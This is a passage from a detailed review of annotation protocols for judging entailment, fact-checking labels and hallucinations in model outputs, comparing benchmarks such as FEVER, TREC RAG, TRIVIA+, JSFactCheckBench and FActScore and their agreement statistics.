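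The 2019 student study also had a fourth label, "don't know", for annotators who could not decide. By contrast, Voorhees considered using "unknown" as the final label whenever the two assessors disagreed, which would have raised that label's share of the RTE pairs from 40% to 47%. "Unknown" would then have covered both pairs where the text leaves the question open and pairs where the assessors read the text differently.

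Some dataset designers define neutral more narrowly. For the Slovenian dataset SI-NLI, Klemen, Žagar and colleagues (2022), in *Annotation guidelines*, told writers to keep neutral hypotheses close to the premise's subject, so "It's raining outside" was not acceptable after "John bought 5 apples". Doing well on these neutral pairs therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise an irrelevant web page.

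When annotators check a model's answers against retrieved sources, the developer needs to know why they labeled a claim neutral. An off-topic source suggests that the search went wrong, while a plausible detail missing from a relevant source suggests that the model added it. A follow-up question, such as "Is this source about the subject of the claim?", is enough to separate the two cases.

### Three sets of guidelines for the same 100 pairs

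Kalouli, Real and colleagues, in *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, tested how much the guidelines matter. They divided nine graduate students in computer science and linguistics into three equal teams and gave each team the same 100 pairs, half from SICK and half from SNLI. The first team used SNLI's definitions, reworded for judging existing pairs. The second used the more detailed 2019 guidelines, with the imagined photo. The third got only a sentence or so explaining the labels. Each student labelled the pairs alone, gave a reason for each label and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5.

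The researchers chose 50 of the pairs because they looked clear-cut and 50 because they looked controversial. One controversial pair was "A woman is making a clay pot" and "An artist is sculpting with clay", where the label depends on whether anyone who makes a pot is an artist. The table gives each team's agreement out of 100, but the paper doesn't specify the measure.

| Guidelines | Agreement, clear-cut pairs | Agreement, controversial pairs | Average difficulty rating |
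|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI definitions | 72.1 | 51.9 | 2.14 |
| Detailed 2019 guidelines | 76.7 | 52.5 | 1.95 |
| Brief label definitions | 50.8 | 38.9 | 1.5 |

The team with almost no guidance agreed least but found the task easiest. They probably had fewer rules to weigh and didn't notice that their teammates were using different ones. A pilot in which annotators report no difficulties is therefore weak evidence that the instructions are clear.

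The detailed guidelines did slightly better than SNLI's on clear-cut pairs and hardly any better on controversial ones. The gap was larger in a second analysis, which used the students' own difficulty ratings to decide which pairs were controversial. Agreement on those pairs was 35.3 with the detailed guidelines and 20.6 with SNLI's, but the two figures come from different sets of pairs because each team had in effect picked its own, 14 in one case and 20 in the other.

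In all three teams, annotators agreed less on controversial pairs than on clear-cut ones. Kalouli and colleagues conclude that some disagreement will remain under any guidelines. The clay pot example is consistent with this, but they tried only three sets of guidelines, and a better set might still remove the disagreement. Later research on disagreement among careful annotators broadly supports their conclusion.

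They also take the third team's low agreement as evidence against Manning's view that annotation should be as natural as possible. The result does show that annotation is less reliable when people are left to their own judgment. But Manning's concern was closer to validity. If ordinary readers infer different things, guidelines that make them agree may hide this.

Only one team of three used each set of guidelines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the people. One unusually strict student could have shifted a team's score considerably. The gap between some guidance and almost none is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between the two full sets of guidelines is too small.

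### How one manual changed

Successive versions of Masaryk University's *Natural Language Inference Annotation manual*, written for labelling Czech translations of SNLI, show how designers repair guidelines. The instructions in version 2 were little more than a list of four labels: the hypothesis follows from the premise, it cannot follow from the premise, it does neither, or the translation is bad. With only this list, annotators would have had the same trouble with the woman and her bag as SICK's annotators did.

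By version 17, the manual had rules for several of these problems:

- The sentences describe photographs, which annotators can't see but should imagine.
- Annotators should assume that the two sentences are connected, so that a man in one and a human in the other are the same person.
- They should use common sense about what is impossible. "A man rides a bicycle" rules out "the man is washing his hands", even though someone could conceivably do both.
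- They should mark the words that decided the label, and say how those words are related.

The last of these also helps the designers, who can see from the marked words when annotators have misunderstood a rule.

The repair was incomplete. Version 17 still lists, as a typical case, that a pair is neutral if the *premise* adds new information. This looks like a slip for "hypothesis", because elsewhere the manual associates neutral with new information in the hypothesis. Under the rule as written, the premise "A man is riding a horse on the beach" and the hypothesis "A guy is riding a horse" are neutral, since the premise adds the beach. But the rule just before it makes the pair an entailment because the hypothesis is more general. Having someone apply each rule literally to a few simple pairs would expose this kind of error.

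Version 17 labels a pair as contradiction if the sentences describe unrelated actions by different people. The 2019 guidelines would label the same pair neutral, even though both protocols start from an imagined photo. Merging the two sets of labels would therefore mix conflicting labels for the same kind of pair.

### Clues left by writing to order

SNLI and MultiNLI have another weakness, which comes from asking people to write a hypothesis for each label. Someone who has to write hundreds of false descriptions soon finds shortcuts, such as adding "not" or "nobody" to a caption, or saying that the person in it is asleep, which rules out almost any other activity. Those words therefore became clues to the contradiction label.

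Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it chose the correct label for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about a third for guessing. The labels may be correct, but a model can use clues in the hypotheses to score well on such data without comparing the two texts, which is the ability the test is supposed to measure.

For SI-NLI, Klemen and colleagues still had annotators write the hypotheses but banned obvious shortcuts. Writers could not simply negate the premise, repeatedly use "slept" for contradictions, or make a sentence neutral by adding an extra item to it. At least a third of each hypothesis had to differ from the premise. Such rules can remove the clues designers already know about, but writers may well develop new habits.

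Having annotators label sentences that a model has already written avoids the problem, because the text is fixed before they choose a label and they can't tailor the wording to the label. If the false sentences still share some wording, this reflects how the model writes.

The way researchers select existing text can leave clues as well. For the first RTE challenge, annotators chose many of the pairs themselves and tried to keep shared vocabulary from revealing the label. They overcorrected, so false pairs outnumbered true ones among those with very similar wording. Sampling a model's answers at random and labelling all of them avoids this. The sample may contain few false claims, but a team that writes extra ones to balance the labels will bring back the original problem.

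## Supported, refuted or not enough information: labels and evidence rules

In natural language inference, annotators receive both the premise and the hypothesis. Fact-checkers usually start with only a claim and have to find the premise themselves. Their labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" resemble the inference labels "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". Anyone with both texts can check a neutral label, but "not enough information" also depends on where the annotator searched and for how long, so a better search can change it even when the claim and the facts stay the same.

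### How hard FEVER's annotators searched

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced 185,445 claims that many later benchmarks have built on. Annotators wrote the claims by taking facts from the opening sections of Wikipedia pages and altering many of them, for example by swapping one name for another. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim without knowing which sentence it came from. They saw the opening sections of the page about the claim's subject and of the pages it linked to. They could add any other Wikipedia page, and they selected the sentences they based the label on.

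The researchers defined "not enough information" to mean that nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim. They advised annotators to spend at most two or three minutes, which is too little time to establish this. In practice, the label meant that someone had checked the most likely pages and found nothing decisive.

To measure what the quick search missed, Thorne and colleagues gave 1% of the claims to expert annotators, who searched all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence with no time limit. The ordinary annotators had found 72% of the experts' evidence. Most of the largest shortfalls were harmless. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for example, an expert listed 34 extra sentences, mostly about his films, when one would have been enough. The researchers also checked 227 examples themselves and found four wrong labels. Neither check measured how often a longer search would have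 changed "not enough information" to "supported" or "refuted".

FEVER's organisers later ran a competition for automatic fact-checkers, annotated any new evidence that the programs retrieved, and added it to the test set, as described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018).

Annotators also need to know how strong the evidence must be. Thorne and colleagues wanted "Shakira is Canadian" labelled "not enough information" when the evidence was "Shakira is a Colombian singer", because a person can hold two citizenships. Most readers would call this a refutation, but annotators needed something more explicit, such as a statement that Canada had denied her citizenship. Yet the same paper treats "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" as refuting the claim that Kauai is Fiji's largest island. The two rulings are compatible, since an island can't belong to both Hawaii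 and Fiji, but annotators need outside knowledge to see the difference. Five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68.

### Different ways of lacking evidence

When FEVER's annotators chose "not enough information", they selected no sentences. Researchers who train an automatic checker still need some text to pair with the claim, and the text they choose affects what the checker learns. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) made several versions of a dataset of scientific claims that differed only in this text. One version used a fixed "no evidence" marker, another used an unrelated passage, and a third used a passage that shared many words with the claim but didn't settle it.

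They trained a small language model on each version and tested it on 54 claims paired with passages that human annotators had confirmed were related but insufficient. The model trained on the fixed marker classified none of them correctly, although it had a perfect score on claims paired with the marker. Training on unrelated passages raised the share classified correctly to 22%, and training on related ones raised it to 69%. In most of its errors, the model labelled the claim as supported, apparently because it treated a shared topic as evidence.

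A rule that selects passages related to a claim can't guarantee that they are insufficient to support or refute it. Two annotators reviewed 250 passages that Qiu and colleagues had selected automatically and rejected 10.8%, some because the passage supported or refuted the claim and others because the case was ambiguous or otherwise invalid. People therefore need to read such passages before labeling them "not enough information".

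Some researchers define the label without asking anyone whether the evidence is sufficient. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) based it on whether a search program had returned the summary of the fact-checking article that matched the claim, which it had for 97% of claims. This definition is easy to apply and consistent, but it measures whether the search found a particular article, when a different one could have settled the claim just as well.

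Evidence can also be plentiful but contradictory. AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that fact-checkers investigated, has a separate label for conflicting evidence. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on either the conflicting-evidence or the not-enough-evidence claims. The systems may have been bad at recognising these cases, but the labels may also be partly responsible, since a system that searches differently from the annotators may find evidence they never saw.

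### Three schemes for labelling model outputs

The table applies three current labelling schemes to invented sentences, using the source "The Eiffel Tower in Paris opened in 1889". The first column of labels applies to individual claims, because Niwa and colleagues' annotators judged each claim separately. The other labels apply to whole sentences.

| Sentence | Fact-checking labels | TREC support scale | TRIVIA+ labels |
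|---|---|---|---|
| "The tower opened in 1889." | Supported | Full support | Supported |
| "It was built for a World's Fair." | Not enough information | No support | Not mentioned |
| "It opened in 1899." | Refuted | No support | Contradicted |
| "It opened in 1889 and was built for a World's Fair." | Supported; not enough information | Partial support | Not mentioned |
| "It is in Paris and opened in 1899." | Supported; refuted | Partial support | Contradicted |
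| "I hope this helps!" | None of the three | No support | Supplementary |

TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024 it tested systems that answer questions with citations. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how assessors compared each sentence of an answer with a passage it cited. They chose full support if the passage supported all the information in the sentence, and partial support if it supported only some. A sentence with no citation automatically counted as having no support. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 track used the same scale.

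Partial support is the middle label on the scale, and it requires the source to back at least part of the sentence. A source that neither confirms nor contradicts the sentence gives it no support. In an example from Upadhyay and colleagues, one sentence says that Jackie Robinson broke racial barriers and that representation remains a critical concern. The cited page discusses Robinson, and the sentence is labeled partial support. Another sentence cites the same page for the effects of COVID-19 on sport, which the page doesn't discuss, so that sentence is labeled no support.

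The "no support" label also covers both passages that don't address the claim and passages that contradict it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used an earlier version of the scale in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* and stated that a page that gave no support could be "completely irrelevant or contradictory". The TREC definition mentions only irrelevance, so an assessor whose passage is on topic but gives a different date has to work out that "no support" is still the closest label.

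Merging "refuted" and "not enough information" is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether readers can verify a sentence from its citation, because they can't in either case. The merged label is less useful for fixing a system. If the source doesn't address the claim, the sentence may only need a better citation, but if the source contradicts it, the sentence is probably wrong.

For TRIVIA+, presented in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had people label each sentence of 3,224 answers to questions about supplied articles. The labels distinguish claims the article contradicts from claims it doesn't address. The "Supplementary" label is for remarks that need no evidence, such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article".

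They based their labels on those of FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark that tests whether models' long answers stick to a supplied document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the labels as "supported", "unsupported", "contradictory" and "no_rad", the last for greetings, opinions and other sentences that need no source. These labels appear in prompts for the language models that grade the answers, and human annotators don't use them. The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), has the same test questions but newer judge models.

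In both projects, the final verdict does not show whether the source contradicted a claim or did not address it. FACTS Grounding fails a whole answer for one unsupported claim, and TRIVIA+ gives each answer the strictest label that any of its sentences received. A developer has to check the sentence labels to find out what went wrong.

When two labels seem equally relevant to a sentence, TRIVIA+ gives "contradicted" priority over all others and "not mentioned" priority over "supported". In the researchers' example, an answer says that the Battle of Gettysburg took place near Gettysburg and resulted in over 50,000 casualties. The article gives the place but not the number, so the label is "not mentioned". A TREC assessor would choose partial support, which gives credit for the place but doesn't record whether the article omitted the number or gave a different one.

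The TRIVIA+ annotators could look up general terms online but not facts about particular people, events or dates. One answer described Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer, but the article quoted him without giving his job. The correct label was "not mentioned", even though a search would have confirmed the title. This is the right rule for faithfulness, and the example makes it clear.

Another example from the guidelines is less convincing. An answer gives a bank's share price "today, August 08, 2024" as 39.53, and the article gives the same price with a timestamp of August 1. The guidelines label this a contradiction, but the article contains nothing about August 8, and the price could have been the same a week later. "Not mentioned" therefore seems at least as good a label. On items with three votes, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.46. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute the difficulty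 partly to the length of the articles, but debatable rules like this one probably added to it.

### What partial support is worth

To score a system, the TREC organisers gave full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. In their worked example, one passage partially supports the first of an answer's three sentences, another fully supports the second, and the third sentence has no citation.

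Weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

Weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

Precision divides by the number of citations, so it falls when a system cites passages that don't support its sentences. Recall divides by the number of sentences, so it also falls when a system leaves sentences without citations.

Thakur and colleagues intended precision to penalise systems that cite too much. However, a sentence could have up to 20 citations, and the assessors had time to judge only the first. A system could therefore add 19 irrelevant citations to a well-supported sentence without lowering its precision. If every sentence had at least one citation, precision and recall were identical.

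The weight of 0.5 for partial support is a convention. A sentence with nine supported details and one unsupported detail scores the same as a sentence with one supported and nine unsupported. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) used the same three grades for another TREC task but counted partial support as no support, because the grade doesn't show which information is missing. Under that rule, the three-sentence answer would score 0.5 for precision and 0.33 for recall.

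The score given to partial support can affect results considerably. In 2024, assessors who worked without machine suggestions chose partial support for 1,652 of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs and full support for 2,752. The average score for these pairs is 0.53 if partial support counts as half and 0.41 if it counts as zero.

Partial support is also hard to score when citations complement each other. Liu and colleagues describe a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, where one cited page covers the heart and the other covers cholesterol. They asked annotators whether the pages together supported the sentence, and gave both citations full credit if so. Under the 2024 TREC rules, an assessor would look only at the first page, and the sentence would score 0.5. In RAGTIME, the sentence would count as unsupported, because each cited document had to support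 the whole sentence alone. A sentence like this may be better cited than most, so designers who grade citations one at a time should also ask whether the citations together support the sentence.

### A complete protocol: JSFactCheckBench

JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark by Niwa and colleagues, has unusually detailed rules for evidence. Each label holds as of a reference time, which is the date the researchers collected the evidence unless the claim names another. Without a reference time, "Alice is the CEO of Company X" could be true when an annotator checks it and false when someone later uses the label to test a model. The answers to 46% of the benchmark's questions could change over time, some within days.

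The 1,397 permitted domains fall into four groups:

- Domains that the Japanese registry issues only to verified organisations, such as government bodies, universities and companies.
- The sites of 73 members of the national newspaper association.
- The sites of companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange.
- Sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites at least twice on pages about politics, incidents, disasters and elections.

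The researchers added the last two groups after a pilot in which annotators needed sources outside the other groups. They excluded two fact-checking sites, which might have given away the verdict, and several blogging platforms.

An allowlist of approved domains keeps annotators from relying on whatever page they happen to find, but it applies to whole domains rather than individual pages. A company's own site is a good source for what the company sells, but if the site is on the list, annotators can also use it to judge whether the product works, for which it is a poor source.

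For each claim, a language model wrote a search query. The researchers took the top 30 results, kept those from permitted domains and gave all three annotators the same pages, up to ten per claim, so that annotators couldn't disagree merely because their searches returned different results. But annotators read the pages in order and stopped once they could decide, so they may have read different numbers of pages and missed a later page that contradicted an earlier one.

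Annotators recorded the link they relied on, the decisive passage and the time. If the claim was false, they also marked the shortest part of it that could be rewritten to make the whole claim correct. In "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899", this would be "1899". The mark let reviewers see which error the annotator had found.

Some statements have no truth value to check. The guidelines list four kinds, which share the label "unevaluable":

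| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| A relative judgement with no standard | "The Japanese government allocates a large budget to scholarship programs for international students." |
| A hypothetical | "If such an incident really did occur, the truth will come to light." |
| A remark about the speaker | "I cannot provide detailed information about specific incidents or individuals." |
| A value judgement | "The government should be more transparent." |

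If the first example included the size of the budget, annotators would check it like any other claim. Without this label, annotators would probably mark many such statements "not enough information", which would wrongly suggest that a longer search might settle them.

Claims that something has not happened need their own rule, because few pages report the absence of an event. One such claim was that the Japan Meteorological Agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024. If none of the candidate pages mentioned an announcement, annotators chose "supported", left the link blank and added a comment. This is reasonable only if the pages include places where an announcement would have appeared. Annotators should check this too, because otherwise they could mark a false claim "supported" after a poor search.

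### Combining votes when one annotator finds evidence

One annotator's vote with evidence overrode two votes of "not enough information", and a majority vote settled any conflict between "supported" and "refuted". The label "unevaluable" was used only if all three annotators chose it. These rules settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest.

Letting one annotator's vote override two others makes sense if those two missed the evidence, but less sense if they read the same passage and thought it insufficient. For example, if one annotator had accepted "Colombian singer" as proof that Shakira isn't Canadian, that vote would have overridden two that followed FEVER's stricter rule. The form had a field for pages that failed to settle a claim, so a researcher could use it to look for such cases and send them to adjudication.

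The override also fits badly with the rule for events that haven't happened. Niwa and colleagues justify the override by saying that a verdict comes with evidence, but for these claims "supported" may come with none. One annotator who considered the pages adequate would overrule two who doubted it, even though nobody had found a relevant passage.

The final labels were:

| Label | Claims | Share |
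|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | 559 | 29.2% |
| Unevaluable | 175 | 9.1% |

Only two claims had no candidate pages, so "not enough information" almost always meant that annotators had pages to read but couldn't decide from them. One example is the claim that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born at 21:03 on July 5, 1994. A biography or an old interview might settle it, but neither was likely to be among the ten pages.

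With so many undecided claims, the models' apparent error rate depends heavily on how a researcher counts them. Among the evaluable claims, the rate is 14% if "not enough information" counts as correct, 47% if it counts as an error, and 21% if the researcher excludes the undecided claims too. A study that reports a single error rate should therefore also give the number of undecided claims.

The work took 294 hours, or nine minutes per claim across the three annotators. Each annotator spent about three minutes on a claim, close to the time given to FEVER's annotators, who also had to find pages themselves when the ones on the screen weren't enough.

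### Checking the search as well as the reading

The relabellers who checked 50 of the claims were given the decisive passage, so their 94% agreement tests only how they read it. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 84% to 98%.

The check is hardest to interpret for "not enough information", because annotators recorded no passage when they chose that label. If the sample included such claims, the missing passage would have been a clue to the label. If it didn't, the check left out the label that depends most on the search.

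Niwa and colleagues tested six language models on the benchmark using macro-F1, which averages performance across the three labels and has a maximum of 1. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when given the decisive passage, but between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find the evidence among excerpts from up to ten pages. People may be better than models at finding the evidence, but a check that supplies the passage doesn't test whether they are.

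A better check would give new annotators the claim and all the candidate pages, without the passage or any hint of the label. At three minutes a claim, relabelling 50 claims would take each person about two and a half hours. This check would still miss evidence outside the ten pages. To find that evidence, someone would need to search without a time limit, as FEVER's experts did, on a sample of the "not enough information" claims and report how many labels changed.

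## Whole answers, sentences, claims or marked spans: the unit of judgement

TREC's assessors needed a "partial support" label because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported details. Annotators who judge smaller pieces of text need it less often, but someone has to prepare those pieces, and a mistake at that stage can change the labels.

Most protocols ask annotators to label the whole answer, each sentence or each claim, or to mark spans, meaning the exact words that are wrong. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the choice of unit matters. In the source text, the authorities investigate Philips for a month after it sells more than 250,000 units on Amazon, and the police then let it continue trading. A one-sentence summary makes three errors: it calls the sales a record,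 names Amazon as the company under investigation, and says the police ordered the company to stop operating.

| Unit | What annotators would record | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Unsupported | Doesn't show how many errors there are, or where |
| Sentence | Unsupported | Adds nothing here, because the summary is one sentence |
| Claim | "Amazon was investigated": unsupported; "The investigation lasted a month": supported; and so on | Someone has to write the list, and the wrong company name appears in several claims |
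| Span | "record", "Amazon", "cease operations" | Annotators may mark different words for the same error |

Peisakhovsky and colleagues chose a fifth option and wrote a sentence describing each error, such as "the text says Philips, not Amazon". Descriptions can express any error, but they are harder to compare because two people will word the same error differently.

### What a single label misses

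Giving each answer a single label saves less work than it seems to, because an annotator still has to check every detail to label it properly, and many evidently don't. Peisakhovsky and colleagues re-examined 500 summaries that an earlier project had labelled consistent with their sources. They reviewed possible errors suggested by a language model and found that 128 of the summaries contained at least one error.

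Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators pass a summary when most of it is right. They had five language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then scored each summary by both the minimum of its sentence labels, which fails it for a single bad sentence, and the mean, which is the share of good sentences. The human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. The gaps were modest. On the largest benchmark, the correlations for the most accurate model were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum.

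Unreliable models could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the minimum completely but barely moves the mean. To check this, the researchers looked at summaries that people had passed even though all five models had flagged the same sentence or sentences. A reviewer confirmed 61 of 78 flagged sentences as real errors. This is good evidence that the human labels are too lenient, but it doesn't show why. Annotators may have noticed the errors and forgiven them, as the averaging explanation suggests, or missed them.

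Judging smaller units makes scores more consistent. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of scoring 120 long summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. In the first, three annotators rated each whole summary, on a 100-point scale for the stories and a five-point scale for the articles. In the second, three annotators judged each clause yes or no, and the summary's score was the share of clauses they accepted. The table gives the average standard deviation between annotators' scores after conversion to a 100-point scale, so lower figures mean closer scores.

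| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with limits on copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order. The clause scores were steadier, but the smaller unit may not be the only reason, because the experiment also replaced a rating scale with yes-or-no answers, and the story ratings came from an earlier study with different annotators. Two annotators can reject different clauses and still give a summary the same score, so close scores don't prove that they agreed on where the errors were.

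Judging clauses takes less time than their number suggests. In a related test on the stories, annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause overall but nearly two minutes for each of the first five, probably because they were still learning the story, so it makes sense to give one person all the clauses from a summary. Judging a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries similarly (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was between 0.78 and 0.89), but the standard deviation rose by 30% to 40%.

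### Splitting an answer into claims

Clauses are easy to find from conjunctions and punctuation. Claims take more work, because each one has to make sense on its own. Suppose a model writes, "Paris held a World's Fair in 1889. The Eiffel Tower opened that year, and it is still the tallest structure there and the most beautiful." The second sentence can be split in four steps:

1. Divide it into single statements: "The Eiffel Tower opened that year", "It is still the tallest structure there" and "It is the most beautiful structure there".
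2. Replace pronouns with names, so that "it" becomes "the Eiffel Tower".
3. Restore missing times and places from the surrounding text. "That year" becomes "in 1889", and "there" becomes "in Paris".
4. Drop whatever evidence can't settle, in this case the claim about beauty.

Both remaining claims are true. But if the person or program splitting the sentence drops "there" instead of replacing it, the second claim becomes "The Eiffel Tower is still the tallest structure". An annotator would mark this as refuted, although the model's sentence was correct. If "that year" stays in the first claim, an annotator who sees only the claim can't tell which year to check and will probably choose "not enough information".

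Researchers call the first step decomposition, and they call restoring context decontextualization. In the pilot for *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), annotators could switch between the bare claim and the version with context restored. This is a sensible precaution because it let them notice when the added context had changed the meaning.

Restoring every detail to a claim creates a different problem, because one wrong detail then makes the whole claim fail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) discusses a sentence that gives France's population in 2026 as 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. Without the exclusion, an annotator might refute the figure using a total that includes those departments. The paper's program keeps the details together for checking but scores the population, the year and the exclusion separately, so a wrong year lowers the score by one point out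 of three. Human annotators could do something similar by reading the full claim and marking the part that is wrong.

### Claim labels in FActScore

The best-known protocol for judging claims comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI, all in now-obsolete versions, for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT split the biographies into short facts, and human annotators revised the lists, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers then compared each fact with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. A system's score was the average share of supported facts in its biographies. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

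Judging individual facts showed that about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single label per sentence would have hidden one or the other. Annotation cost about $4 per biography, or roughly 12 cents a fact. Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 a claim, but that covered three annotators and evidence from many websites, so the unit is only one influence on cost.

Two fact-checkers labelled a tenth of the data. Their agreement, uncorrected for chance, was 96% on facts from InstructGPT, 90% on those from ChatGPT and 88% on those from PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues attributed only 21% of the disagreements to annotators' mistakes. Many of the others were debatable, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" when he had produced one music video. Both fact-checkers received the same list of facts, so the agreement figures don't measure whether two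 people would have split a biography into the same facts.

How a sentence is split into claims can affect the score even when every label is right. One sentence said that Ylona Garcia had appeared in three television shows, and Wikipedia supported only one of the appearances. Scoring only the three appearances would give 33%. But the sentence was split into eight facts, including that one of the programmes is a television show and what its initials stand for. Four of the eight were supported, giving 50%. Instructions for splitting should specify whether such background details count as claims.

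### Why some benchmarks stay with sentences

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original sentences in its benchmark of long reports written by AI research agents, to "minimize noise from imperfect sub-claim extraction". Annotators judge each sentence with the full report as context, so nobody has to replace pronouns or add missing dates. If any part of a sentence is inconclusive or contradicted, the whole sentence gets that label. TRIVIA+ also uses sentences.

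Splitting may add less noise than this suggests. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. One misstated the answer, and 13 made sense only in context. However, the answers were biographies and similar factual texts. A sentence that draws a conclusion from several scientific papers is probably harder to divide.

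Accurate splitting isn't enough if the parts are harder to judge. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting real-world claims helped automatic checkers when each part had its own evidence and a reliable label. Splitting could make no difference or do harm when labels were noisy or evidence was gathered only for the whole claim. For human annotators, the equivalent precaution is to find evidence for each claim separately. When that isn't feasible, sentences are safer to judge, although annotators may be lenient with them too. Zhang and colleagues found unsupported claims in some sentences that people had accepted.

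### When one wrong claim fails the whole answer

After labelling the parts of an answer, researchers often need one label for the whole answer. TRIVIA+ uses the strictest label given to any part, so one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. This rule is reasonable if readers need to trust everything in the answer, but it also means that an annotator who mistakenly marks one part as wrong can cause the whole answer to be mislabelled.

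Suppose an answer has ten claims, and an annotator labels each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten labels are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If all ten claims are true, any mistake fails the answer, so the annotator wrongly fails about 40% of such answers. If one claim is false, the annotator passes the answer only by missing that claim and labelling the other nine correctly, which happens about 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁹). The rule produces many more false alarms than misses.

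The problem gets worse as answers get longer. ChatGPT's biographies in FActScore averaged about 35 facts, and at the same annotator accuracy, an entirely correct biography of that length would pass only 17% of the time. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because an annotator's mistakes often cluster, for example when they misread a source and mislabel several claims. For a given accuracy, clustering leaves more answers without any mistakes.

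But annotators can be much less accurate than 95%. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues report that individual TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77% of the time after two rounds of training. At that rate, one person would label all three sentences of a short answer correctly only 46% of the time. The project collected several votes per sentence to improve accuracy.

Long answers also fail more often even when the annotators make no mistakes. If each of a model's claims has an independent 98% chance of being correct, about 90% of its five-claim answers will be free of errors, but only 49% of its 35-claim answers will be. This rule therefore favours models that write shorter answers. The share of correct claims doesn't have this bias, but it can make a serious error look trivial, since an answer with one false claim in 35 still scores 97%. Reporting both figures, along with the average number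 of claims per answer, avoids most of the confusion.

### Spans: whether, what type and where

Two annotators marking spans can disagree about whether there is an error, what type it is, and where it begins and ends. If one marks "1899" in "The tower opened in 1899" and the other marks "opened in 1899", they have found the same error. Yet their overlap, the number of characters both marked divided by the number at least one marked, is 4/14, or 0.29.

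Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, measured the three kinds of agreement separately. Their annotators read answers to questions about images, in four languages, and marked whatever the image didn't support. They also chose a type for each error, such as an invented object or a wrong count. Three people annotated each answer. These are the results for answers that a model had preselected to include more of the rarer errors:

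| Question | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an error? | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 |
| What type is it? | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.41 for all answers; 0.50 where all three annotators found an error |
| Where is it? | Overlap | 0.42; 0.31 if the types also had to match |

Annotators disagreed a lot on the first question, so clearer rules about boundaries would not have been enough. The overlap figures can't be compared directly with alpha because they aren't corrected for chance. They also partly reflect disagreement on the first question, since two annotators have no overlap if only one of them marked anything. Measuring overlap only where both found the same error would isolate disagreement about boundaries.

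Agreement on whether an answer contained an error also varied with the material. It was 0.41 for randomly chosen answers and 0.57 for answers that people had written to contain a planned mistake. The same annotators judged both sets, so high agreement may mean that the errors were easy to spot.

As in JSFactCheckBench, annotators had to mark only the part that needed correcting, but they didn't always do so. In one French example, a model said that a black sheep was grazing. All three annotators marked this as an invention, but they highlighted 90, 111 and 168 characters, the last being the entire answer. *Enoki* (2026) also reports that annotators of other data often marked a whole phrase around a small error.

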